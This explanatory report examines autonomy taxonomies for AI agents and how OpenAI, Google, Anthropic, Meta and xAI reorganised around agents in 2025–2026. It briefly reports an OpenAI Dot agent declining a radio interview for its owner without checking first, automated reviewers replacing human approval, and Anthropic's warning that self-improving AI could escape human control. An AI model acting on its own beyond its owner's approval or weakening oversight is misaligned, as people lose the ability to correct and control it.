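J3016's most useful feature for AI is that it gives the person a definite role, which OpenAI's levels don't. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. An investigator would want to know whether a member of staff was supposed to be checking its actions. Knowing that the agent was at OpenAI's Level 3 wouldn't settle this, because that level covers both an agent whose user approves every step and one that runs while its user is away. Feng and colleagues' user roles would settle it, and DeepMind's Autonomy Levels would at least narrow the possibilities.

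SAE's committee notes that the roles in J3016 are technical rather than legal, and lawmakers still have to decide who pays for a crash. But it is much easier for them to attach liability to a clearly defined role than to a word like "agent". Tesla's experience in California suggests that if a law imposed duties only on unsupervised agents, some AI companies would probably add an approval prompt that users accept without reading and call their agents supervised.

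An AI company could also borrow the operational design domain by listing the tasks its agents can handle. OpenAI's agents are much more reliable at some research tasks than at others, so announcing an "automated research intern" without such a list is rather like announcing a Level 4 car without saying where it can drive itself. Additions to the list would also show progress that autonomy levels don't measure, as Waymo's expansion from city to city does.

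The handover problem applies only partly to AI agents. A driver may have to take over a car at 65 miles an hour within seconds, while a coding agent that gets stuck can usually wait until morning. Partial autonomy should therefore be safer in office software than on a motorway, and AI companies have less reason than Google had to skip it. The exceptions are agents whose mistakes are quick and hard to reverse, such as those that make payments or change a live website. A person who has stopped paying attention to one of these agents can't step in in time, just as Google's employee couldn't have while looking for a laptop.

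SAE's committee has insisted for years that Level 4 isn't better than Level 2, but carmakers still sell "Level 2+". The similar warning that Morris and colleagues attached to DeepMind's Autonomy Levels may also fail to prevent misreadings.

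## How have AI labs reorganised around agents?

Between early 2025 and late 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all devoted more staff and products to agents. OpenAI changed the most, and its changes are the best documented, partly because reporters repeatedly obtained its internal memos.

### OpenAI before the change

In 2025 OpenAI had three main parts: Research, Compute and Applications. Altman hired Fidji Simo to run Applications. In OpenAI's *Leadership expansion with Fidji Simo*, he wrote that the company was growing fast enough to pursue several huge efforts "simultaneously".

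Agents were one of OpenAI's many product lines in 2025. The company released its coding agent, Codex, in May. In July, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent with its own computer, which could, for example, plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI launched an app for making and sharing Sora videos in September, and Atlas, a web browser that could carry out tasks for its user, in October.

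The consumer agents had a poor start. According to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), reviewers at Ars Technica found that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's agent mode lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to refocus on the core ChatGPT experience, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. OpenAI was then narrowing its work to protect ChatGPT.

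### The automated researcher becomes the "North Star"

By March 2026 Simo wanted OpenAI to concentrate instead on coding tools and business customers. She told a company-wide meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. She also called Anthropic's recent success a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were already deciding which work mattered less.

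OpenAI changed its research plan in the same month. Heaven reported on 20 March that the company had made an automated AI researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. The goal was meant to bring together research on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Interpretability fits this goal reasonably well, since people would need some way to check on a system that works alone for weeks.

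The decision came from the part of OpenAI under Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who sets the company's long-term research goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* described the research intern as his main focus. He regarded Codex, a product team's coding agent, as a very early version of the automated researcher, so it had become the starting point for the company's main research goal.

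In a weekend, Pachocki's agents could finish experiments that used to take him a week to code, but he wouldn't let one "take the reins and design the whole thing". Even so, he expected data centres eventually to do the work of entire corporations, such as OpenAI or Google, with only a handful of people involved. This is essentially OpenAI's Level 5, and he warned that it would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree.

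OpenAI's North Star decision is the clearest case of a lab organising its research around an autonomy milestone. OpenAI set dates and named the strands of research affected, and the person who set the goal explained it himself. But OpenAI didn't say how many researchers or GPUs it moved, so the change may partly have been a new label for existing work.

### Closing Sora and other "side quests"

Four days after Heaven's article, OpenAI told employees that it would close Sora. The company told Axios that it wanted to focus its staff and computers more narrowly (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). It also dropped a plan to add video generation to ChatGPT.

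Sora was a tool-like system that generated videos from users' descriptions. Its closure could therefore be evidence that agents are displacing tools, depending on where the resources went.

- **Staff.** Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hoped would help it build robots.
- **Computing power.** Parekh, in *AI*, quotes The Information's report that Altman told staff the closure would free computing resources to run "Spud". This was the company's name for its next major family of models.

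Neither destination was directly the automated researcher. A general model like Spud could answer questions just as well as it could run agents.

Executives had argued about Sora for some time before OpenAI shut it down. According to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), it used so much computing power that other teams didn't have enough. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, added that Sora didn't earn enough to justify this and that people in the industry thought rival video models were better. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for Sora, but the investment never went through. Disney and OpenAI staff were working together on a Sora project half an hour before the Disney team learned of the shutdown.

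On the day OpenAI announced the closure, it changed Simo's title from chief executive of applications to chief executive of "AGI deployment". Reuters linked the new title to a plan to put more of OpenAI's products into a single "super-app".

OpenAI had stopped two other projects by the middle of May. It shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT after objections from staff, advisers and investors, and it halted OpenAI for Science, a programme meant to help scientists make discoveries with AI. OpenAI's North Star, the automated researcher, is still supposed to work on mathematics, physics and biology, but it would do much of the research itself instead of assisting scientists. OpenAI described the stopped projects internally as side quests, according to The Next Web. Some of the scientific work may have continued in other teams.

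### "Maximum focus toward the agentic future"

Simo went on medical leave in early April, and Greg Brockman took over the product organisation, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported. On 15 May he made the arrangement permanent and combined ChatGPT, Codex and the service that outside developers use into one organisation.

In a memo to staff, quoted in part by The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was bringing its product work together "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future". He wanted to win both consumers and businesses. OpenAI's product strategy for 2026 was to go all-in on agents, according to AI Nexus Daily's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026), a copy of a story in The Verge. Brockman therefore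 planned to "invest in a single agentic platform" and merge ChatGPT and Codex into one product.

The appointments fit that explanation. Thibault Sottiaux, who had built Codex, took charge of the core product and platform for every kind of customer, so he now ran ChatGPT as well as the coding agent. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth, moved to business products. Ashley Alexander moved from health products to consumer products. Vijaye Raji got infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth, according to Particle News' *OpenAI puts Greg Brockman in charge of product*.

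Brockman had also complained on a podcast that OpenAI's supply of computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". Both products are agents, so he was describing agents competing for computing power with each other as well as with everything else.

The passages of the memo that reporters quoted did not mention the research intern or the automated researcher. "The agentic future", much like Google's "agentic era", describes a general direction, with no clear point at which OpenAI would have reached it. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI wanted to simplify its product line before going public.

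Around the same time, OpenAI was replacing at least one tool-like product with agents. Custom GPTs were versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and documents, and most answered questions on a narrow subject. In spring 2026 OpenAI introduced "workspace agents", which could automate work for a whole team. Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation* reported that the company planned a program to convert custom GPTs into agents. Custom GPTs stayed available during the change. Claw Times is a minor site, but if its account is right, this change replaces tools with agents more directly than the closure of Sora did.

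### ChatGPT Work replaces Atlas

OpenAI released the merged product on 9 July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can collect information from a user's apps, produce documents and spreadsheets, and work on a project for hours. It runs on the technology behind Codex. OpenAI also made the Codex app part of a new ChatGPT desktop app, which offered Chat, Work and Codex, and renamed the old desktop app ChatGPT Classic.

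OpenAI gave its reason in the same announcement, calling the launch the first step towards a ChatGPT that "goes beyond answering questions" and helps people turn their ideas into reality. A month earlier, *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) had reported a similar reason for the plan. It cited the Financial Times, whose sources, current and former employees, said the company believed the future belonged to autonomous agents that carry out complex tasks.

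OpenAI closed its Atlas browser on 9 August (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*), about ten months after launching it. The company put a browser inside the new ChatGPT program and said it was building on what it had learned from Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called this a reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing. Google had done much the same with Project Mariner in May.

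ChatGPT Work users can follow the agent's progress, change its direction and approve important actions, so OpenAI didn't present it as fully autonomous. But some of the supervision moved from people to a feature called Auto-review, which has other AI models check important actions before the agent takes them. If these checks replace asking the user, the agent becomes more autonomous.

Presence, another OpenAI product from July, gives businesses' customer service agents less autonomy. By design, each agent starts with one job, such as settling billing disputes, and gets only the information and access that job requires. The business decides what the agent may do alone and when a person should take over. This is similar to listing the conditions in which an automated car can drive itself.

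Simo told staff on the day of the launch that she was stepping down because her illness had worsened. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* lists at least six other senior people who left in the first half of 2026, including a vice-president of research and a former chief product officer. With that much turnover, some changes to OpenAI's teams probably depended more on who was available than on strategy.

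### Dots

OpenAI's next agent, Dots, was for everyday life as well as work. Altman introduced it at the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him describing a "remarkably capable, always-on" agent, inspired by the AI helpers in films. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its owner connects.

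Dots differ from ChatGPT Work mainly in who starts a task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. In one example, a Dot notices that the price of a television its owner recently bought has dropped by $300. It checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The owner is partly an observer and partly an approver, as with Google's Spark.

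Casey Newton of Platformer tried a Dot, OpenAI's paid work agent, before the launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Newton's column, the Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form after finding his lease and searching city websites. Turning down an interview is a small decision, but a human assistant would often check first.

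By then OpenAI's "single agentic platform" existed in its software as well as its organisational structure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) ("A record of OpenAI's annual launch event") reports that one framework ran Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots, and that OpenAI released the framework's code to the public. The company also offered businesses "specialist" Dots for accounting, marketing and legal work.

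OpenAI also kept making tools. The same conference included an interface that lets programmers have a small model choose from a fixed list of options in a fraction of a second, a tightly bounded operation. The company was also building its own document, slide and spreadsheet applications. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, took all this to mean that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be an operating system for work. Altman told the audience that "there are some parts of life that we cannot and should not automate".

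At first only subscribers to plans such as the $100-a-month Pro plan could use Dots. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI limited the launch because the agents needed a lot of computing power and a small launch would show how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, explains that the company had made the agents cheaper to run by sending many tasks to smaller models. OpenAI had also begun to judge models with LifeVal, its own test of chores such as booking classes, ordering groceries and cancelling unwanted email lists. A test like that could outlast any reorganisation, because engineers use it to decide what counts as a better model.

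The company's aim for all these products was a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life", Sottiaux told the Financial Times, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. He did not give a level or date for this aim.

### Google hires for coding agents

In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and several researchers of Windsurf, a start-up that made a code editor with a built-in agent, and paid to license its technology. Google said they would join Google DeepMind to work on agentic coding. Four months later, Google released Antigravity.

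Google later chose Antigravity over Jules and built Spark on the same underlying software. OpenAI similarly built ChatGPT Work from Codex, so both companies based their consumer agents on their agents for programmers.

Google's stated reason was the "agentic era". It didn't cite DeepMind's Autonomy Levels for any of these changes.

### Anthropic had less to give up

Claude Code began as an internal experiment by an Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025, in the same post as its roadmap for Claude to move from assisting to pioneering, and made it generally available that May. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, because Claude Code depended on it. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic as part of the deal.

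In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which applies the same approach to office work. It also expanded Labs, the internal group that had produced Claude Code, saying it wanted more room for experimental products. Mike Krieger stepped down as chief product officer to build products in Labs.

The Decoder pointed out in March 2026 that Anthropic had made far fewer bets than OpenAI and had deliberately stayed out of audio, image and video generation. Anthropic therefore had no video app to close when it concentrated on agents, so its shift is harder to see from cancelled projects, even though agents take up a larger part of its business.

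*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research institute published in June 2026, is the company's own account of the shift. It divides the company's history into periods by how staff used AI, which makes it look like another autonomy ladder.

| Period | Stage | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Building the first Claude | Nothing, as people wrote all the code |
| 2023–2025 | Chatbots | Wrote short pieces of code for people to copy |
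| 2025–2026 | Coding agents | Wrote and edited whole files |
| Mid-2026 | Autonomous agents | Ran code and handed hours of work to other agents |
| "20XX?" | Closing the loop | Would build and train its own successors |

The last stage is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that this was "not inevitable" and could make it easier for people to lose control of AI, so the sequence of stages is partly a warning.

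By October Anthropic was describing the same stage to investors, in the filing that American companies must publish before selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that closing the loop was the core business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. "Core business plan" is his phrase, and companies fill such filings with everything that might go wrong. But a company can be sued for misleading investors, so the filing is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a picture in a product announcement.

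### Meta and xAI

Meta reorganised in June 2025, before it had an agent to sell. Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, to lead it. The next month Zuckerberg described the aim as "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the aim of companies that wanted to automate all valuable work.

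The main product of that vision turned out to be an agent. At Meta's conference in September 2026, Zuckerberg promoted Muse, a personal agent, as a new product on a par with Instagram and WhatsApp. Muse is free, and he said Meta would pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. If it does, an assistant that only gave good advice would earn Meta much less. Zuckerberg says little about autonomy in his stated goal, but the business plan depends on Muse carrying tasks through to a purchase.

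xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the most literal version of OpenAI Level 5. In August 2025 Musk announced Macrohard, a project to build a software company made entirely of AI. The name is a joke about Microsoft, but Musk said the project was real. He reasoned that AI should be able to simulate such companies because they don't manufacture anything physical.

Musk reorganised xAI into four teams in February 2026, saying the company had grown enough to need more structure. One team worked on Macrohard, and the other three worked on the Grok chatbot and its voice, on coding, and on generating images and video. Unlike OpenAI, xAI kept video as a main line of work while it pursued a very ambitious milestone for autonomy. By September it also offered Grok Bots, which Shipper compared to Dots and Muse.

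### Where does the computing power go?

None of the five companies appears to have published how it divides its computing power among training agents, running chatbots, generating video and other research. The available figures are totals or outside estimates.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that about 40% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference while GPT-5 was its main model. The rest would have gone to research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers all five developers, but combines research, training and inference in one estimate for each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026, which doesn't show how much went to Claude Code.

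Even a lab's own accountants would struggle to divide its spending cleanly between chatbots and agents, because both share the same pretraining. They could separate out the later training on long tasks and count the computing power each product uses once it is on sale. Those two numbers would be a far better guide to the lab's priorities than its total spending.

The best available evidence of how much computing power labs give agents is what they have had to ration. OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to a general model. It then withheld Dots from most of its subscribers for two months because the agents used too much. Fortune reported in November that Musk considered the costs of Grok Bots unsustainably high. These cases show that companies offer agents even though they are expensive to run, but they don't show what share of the chips agents get.

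### The main changes, 2025–2026

The last column counts a milestone only if the company stated it when announcing or explaining the change, or if reporters quoted it from a memo.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Autonomy milestone cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code | To help people achieve more | Yes, the roadmap to "pioneers" |
| Jul 2025 | Google hires Windsurf staff | To advance agentic coding | No |
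| Aug 2025 | xAI announces Macrohard | AI should be able to simulate software companies | Yes, the project is one |
| Dec 2025 | Anthropic buys Bun | Claude Code depends on it | No |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI makes an automated researcher its "North Star" | To solve problems too large for people | Yes, with dates in 2026 and 2028 |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI closes Sora | To focus staff and computing power | No |
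| May 2026 | OpenAI merges ChatGPT, Codex and its developer platform | "The agentic future" | No, only a direction |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work and retires Atlas | To go beyond answering questions | No |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI launches Dots | To give people a proactive assistant | No |
| Sep 2026 | Meta promotes Muse as a main product | To add a peer to Instagram and WhatsApp | No |
| Oct 2026 | Google announces the end of Jules | To apply its lessons to Antigravity | No |
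| Oct 2026 | Anthropic tells investors about "closing the loop" | To keep up with rivals | Yes, recursive self-improvement |

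## Did the milestones cause the shift to agents?

At least four things could have pushed AI companies towards agents. Their milestones may have directed staff and computing power that way. Customers may have been paying for agents, or rivals may have forced the change. Or models may have become good enough to work as agents, in which case the roadmaps described a shift that would have happened anyway. These explanations overlap, since a rival is a threat only if it has customers, and few people pay for an agent that doesn't work. But each implies a different order of events and different statements from executives.

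| Explanation | What should come first | Reason executives should give | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | The company adopts a goal, then moves people and GPUs | The goal itself | Companies without the goal make the same change |
| Customers | Sales of agents rise, then the company reorganises | Revenue, or requests from customers | Heavy spending on agents that few people use |
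| Rivals | A competitor succeeds with agents | Fear of falling behind | A company with a clear lead moves first |
| Technology | A better model arrives, and several companies launch agents at about the same time | Agents can now do the work | Users leave much of the new ability unused |

### OpenAI changed direction in three months

The early record fits the technology explanation well. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Google showed its agent prototypes that December, Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex in May. These companies had very different roadmaps, and Google didn't cite DeepMind's levels as a reason for its agents, yet all three released or previewed agents within eight months of o1. OpenAI had put agents on its list before o1, in July 2024. That fits the milestone explanation too, but it would also be true if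 the list had correctly forecast the next step without causing it.

OpenAI's later decisions are more informative. In October 2025 Altman announced the goal of building an automated research intern within 11 months. If that milestone had determined the company's product priorities, OpenAI should have concentrated on agents from then on. But in December he declared his "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI turned towards coding tools and business customers in March 2026, when Fidji Simo called Anthropic's success a wake-up call. The intern goal was already public in December, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI's products changed direction in March.

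Competition explains the urgency, but OpenAI's two main rivals pushed it in different directions. The Next Web cites SimilarWeb's estimate that Gemini's share of web traffic to AI services rose from 5.7% to 21.5% in the year to May 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 86.7% to 64.5%. Losing chat users to Google is a reason to build a better chatbot, which was the purpose of the code red. Anthropic was the threat in coding. OpenAI responded to both, but its response to Anthropic lasted longer, probably because there was more money in coding.

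### What were customers paying for?

Goria, citing the Financial Times, reported that Codex had more than five million weekly users by June 2026, six times as many as at its launch. ChatGPT had more than 900 million, about 180 times as many as Codex. Based on those numbers alone, it would have been odd for OpenAI to put the engineer who built Codex in charge of ChatGPT.

Revenue helps explain the decision. OpenAI's two million business customers supplied about 40% of its revenue, and the Financial Times thought that share could reach 50% by the end of the year. If consumer revenue stayed flat, this would require business revenue to grow by half. But businesses also buy ordinary chat subscriptions and access to OpenAI's models, so only part of that revenue came from agents.

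The link between agents and revenue is clearer at Anthropic. When it bought Bun in December 2025, it announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) six months after its general release. By February 2026 Anthropic put the figure at over $2.5 billion, out of about $14 billion for the whole company. Coding's share was larger than this, because other firms also pay to use Claude in their coding products. One of these products, the code editor Cursor, had itself reached $2 billion in annualised revenue by May, according to The Next Web. Claude Code's growth came before OpenAI's change of direction, as both the customer and rival explanations predict.

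OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web argued that investors would find one platform easier to understand than a collection of apps. EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* added that the company had missed financial and user targets. It also said Anthropic was choosing investors for a funding round that would value it at $900 billion, more than OpenAI's $852 billion. These pressures gave OpenAI good reason to copy the rival whose sales were growing fastest.

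Customer demand explains personal agents much less well. ChatGPT's agent mode lost most of its users in 2025, yet OpenAI still built Dots, which was so expensive to run that the company had to limit access. OpenAI invested before the demand existed, perhaps because executives expected it to follow once the agents improved. Google and Meta were also building personal agents. But personal agents are probably where a shared belief that the future belongs to agents mattered most, even though OpenAI had set no dated milestone for a personal assistant.

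### How much autonomy do users want?

People who pay for an agent don't necessarily want it to work unsupervised. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. The study was also a small test of whether better models were the main cause of longer unattended work. If they were, the longest turns should have jumped with each new release, but they grew smoothly. Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling. New users may have been more cautious, or people may have returned from their holidays to smaller, more tightly defined tasks.

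The same study looked at other companies' agents that run on Claude. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Software engineering made up nearly half of all the actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so the demand for autonomy has so far come largely from programmers. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person checked the results later.

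Figures from August give a better idea of what programmers want. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Users approved 97% of the prompts they received, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Some of the gap between 3% and 39% must exist because most commands are harmless and a plan is easier to disagree with. But people also seem to want a say in what an agent sets out to do, and to find it tedious to supervise how the agent does it. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they would like to be consultants on the plan and observers of its execution. An autonomy ladder that gives the whole product a single level can't represent that preference, and a company trying to move up the ladder could easily remove the checks people want to keep.

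Some people were using the agent more like a tool. According to the February study, 7% of the interruptions happened because users had enough help to continue on their own, and another 7% because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code.

On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or their administrator had already chosen another setting. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It was partly following its users, since by June nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules allowing certain commands to run without asking. But many people never change a default, so any later rise in autonomy will partly reflect Anthropic's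 choice. The figures from before August are therefore better evidence of demand.

### Two companies with different aims

If milestones caused the shift, companies with other goals should have built fewer agents. Thinking Machines Lab and Microsoft AI offer a rough comparison.

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In its founding statement, the lab wrote that it wanted to build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Its July 2026 mission essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, criticised the industry's reliance on time-horizon charts like METR's because they measure what AI can do alone and leave out what people and machines can do together.

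The company's most distinctive work follows from this. In May 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* introduced a system that takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. Most chatbots wait for the user to finish and take in nothing while they answer. This one can correct someone's pronunciation while they are still speaking, or point out a bug as they write it. On a test of how well voice models handle interruptions and background speech, it scored 77.8, compared with 54.3 for the best of the Google, OpenAI and Alibaba models tested. Thinking Machines chose the comparison, but the size of the gap suggests that its much larger rivals had put less effort into this kind of collaboration. Semafor warned that they could soon catch up, since better voice models were already a priority across the industry.

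Even this system includes an agent. When a task needs longer thought, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a second model, which works in the background and sends back results while the first keeps talking.

By late 2026, agents were also prominent in the company's other releases. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which announced its first general model in July, had a section on agentic coding and tool use. In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) described the next generation as better across the board, "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". The company had trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported that it scored 46% on an automation benchmark, up from its predecessor's 5%, and 29% on a test of difficult academic questions, up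 from 12%. Later that month, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) used coding-agent benchmark scores to promote a model small enough for a laptop.

Microsoft AI, the company's in-house group run by Mustafa Suleyman, started with a firmer commitment. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed AI "optimized for specific domains, with real restrictions on autonomy". His leading example was a medical system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control first even at the expense of maximum capability.

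A year later, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) told customers they needed models cheap enough to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". The first three models on the list were for coding and cybersecurity, and Microsoft's menu describes both lines as agentic. That week, Abhijith M B's *Really, really nervous* (2026) contrasted Suleyman's worries about AI that improves AI with Microsoft's plans to put agents on Windows 11 computers.

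Neither company needed an autonomy milestone to start building agents. This is good evidence that demand, competition and better models can produce the shift without one. Suleyman had more or less predicted the competition in the 2025 plan, where he described "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem in which less safe systems might develop faster than safer ones.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, neither company opposed agents outright. Thinking Machines wrote that "what a machine does reliably on its own, it should do", and Microsoft's coding agents can be seen as the domain-specific systems that Suleyman promised. Second, both companies could have been responding to other labs' milestones. A new model has to appear on the same charts as its competitors, so if OpenAI and Anthropic have made long unattended tasks the standard, a smaller company will train for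 them whatever its stated mission.

Technology and milestones are also hard to separate as causes. Thinking Machines quotes documentation for an unnamed leading model, whose developer found its benefits "less clear" when people worked with it interactively, and better when it ran alone for long periods. This finding could fit either explanation. The developer may have pursued autonomy because the model was most useful that way, or it may have trained the model mostly on long unattended tasks to meet a milestone, which would make the model best at those tasks.

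The different missions did affect the rest of what the two companies sell. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines made its money from Tinker, a program that customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater use to adapt models to their own work. Microsoft's products in September, listed alongside Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), included a coding agent and separate models for transcription, speech and images.

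### Have tool-like systems lost out?

The most popular AI tools still have far more users than any agent. In June 2026, Goria still described ChatGPT as a standard question-and-answer chatbot with a huge audience, and Google's AI Overviews reached billions of people. Sora and custom GPTs did lose out in the shift to agents, though Sora was already struggling.

Companies have more often added agents to a successful tool than shut it down. NotebookLM, Google's program for asking questions about a set of documents, is typical. Users originally had to supply the documents themselves. In November 2025 Google added a feature that plans a search, reads websites and returns a report with its sources, but people can still use NotebookLM the old way. OpenAI's combined ChatGPT app likewise kept Chat next to Work and Codex, and the plans Goria reported also included image generation and apps from partners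 such as Canva.

This is good for users as long as the simple version stays easy to find and somebody keeps improving it. Usage figures won't show whether that is happening, because a chat feature can keep hundreds of millions of users out of habit for years after the best engineers have moved to agents.

Scientific tools have done well. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, extending its predictions from proteins to how they bind with other molecules, including drugs, and in 2025 it released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. By late 2025 more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold. Google DeepMind also built scientific agents in the same period, including AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves algorithms. Specialised models need their own data and experts, and they compete less directly with coding agents for staff than a consumer app would. This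 is roughly what the multitask model predicts, though Google's size makes it easier to pursue both tools and agents.

Agents can also increase the demand for tools. An agent that handles phone calls needs a good transcription model, and one that works in a laboratory may need to predict a protein's shape thousands of times. The use of such tools could grow while fewer people operate them directly.

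### What moved research, and what moved products?

Revenue and rivalry explain the shift to agent products better than the milestones do. Coding agents were already selling well when OpenAI reorganised around them, OpenAI executives named Anthropic as a reason for the change, and companies with no autonomy milestone made similar changes. Personal agents are the main exception, because companies built them before demand was proven.

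The milestone explanation is much stronger for OpenAI's research. The company named the automated researcher as the goal that would unite several lines of work, and current customers can't be the reason for that work because the researcher isn't for sale yet. The deadline test is less helpful. Agent use inside OpenAI kept rising after the intern's September deadline, but the 2028 goal was already in place, and researchers' use of agents may have little to do with how much effort went into building them.

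Rivalry could have led OpenAI to automate research even without a milestone. Anthropic told investors that it expected to fall behind if it did not, and Google DeepMind credits AI with speeding up its own work, though it has not announced a comparable date. OpenAI's milestone probably influenced the form that automation took. A lab that only wanted faster science could have put more into tools for scientists. OpenAI had a programme for that, OpenAI for Science, but halted it within two months of making the automated researcher its North Star.

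## Is full autonomy the natural endpoint?

An autonomy ladder puts the least supervised systems at the top. Critics object that this order makes a design choice look like a stage of growth, so that a system under close human control seems unfinished even if its designers never meant to loosen that control. It is easy to see a chatbot, for example, as an immature agent rather than a finished tool. Google encourages this view when it compares Spark to a teenager with a first debit card, because people expect teenagers to grow into independent adults.

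Some of these critics object mainly to the wording of the roadmaps, which they think misleads people about what progress in AI has to look like. Others object to building highly autonomous agents, whatever companies call them. A company could address the first objection by rewording its roadmap, but it would have to give up products to address the second.

### Can people control a highly automated system?

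The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes the most developed complaint about wording. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he traces the problem to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of ten levels of automation, which led designers to assume that any increase in automation reduces human control. He admits that his own textbook repeated the idea.

Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate dimensions, and thinks good designs can often have plenty of both. A phone camera, for example, focuses automatically and corrects for shaky hands, but the user still previews the picture, decides when to take it, and can tap the screen to focus on something else.

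| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Phone camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker, high-speed trading algorithm |

Most of these examples are Shneiderman's. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds trading algorithms that run without oversight, which could destabilise a market before any trader reacts. A coding agent belongs in the top right box if its user edits the plan and can stop the work, and in the bottom right box if the user turns off approvals and leaves it running overnight.

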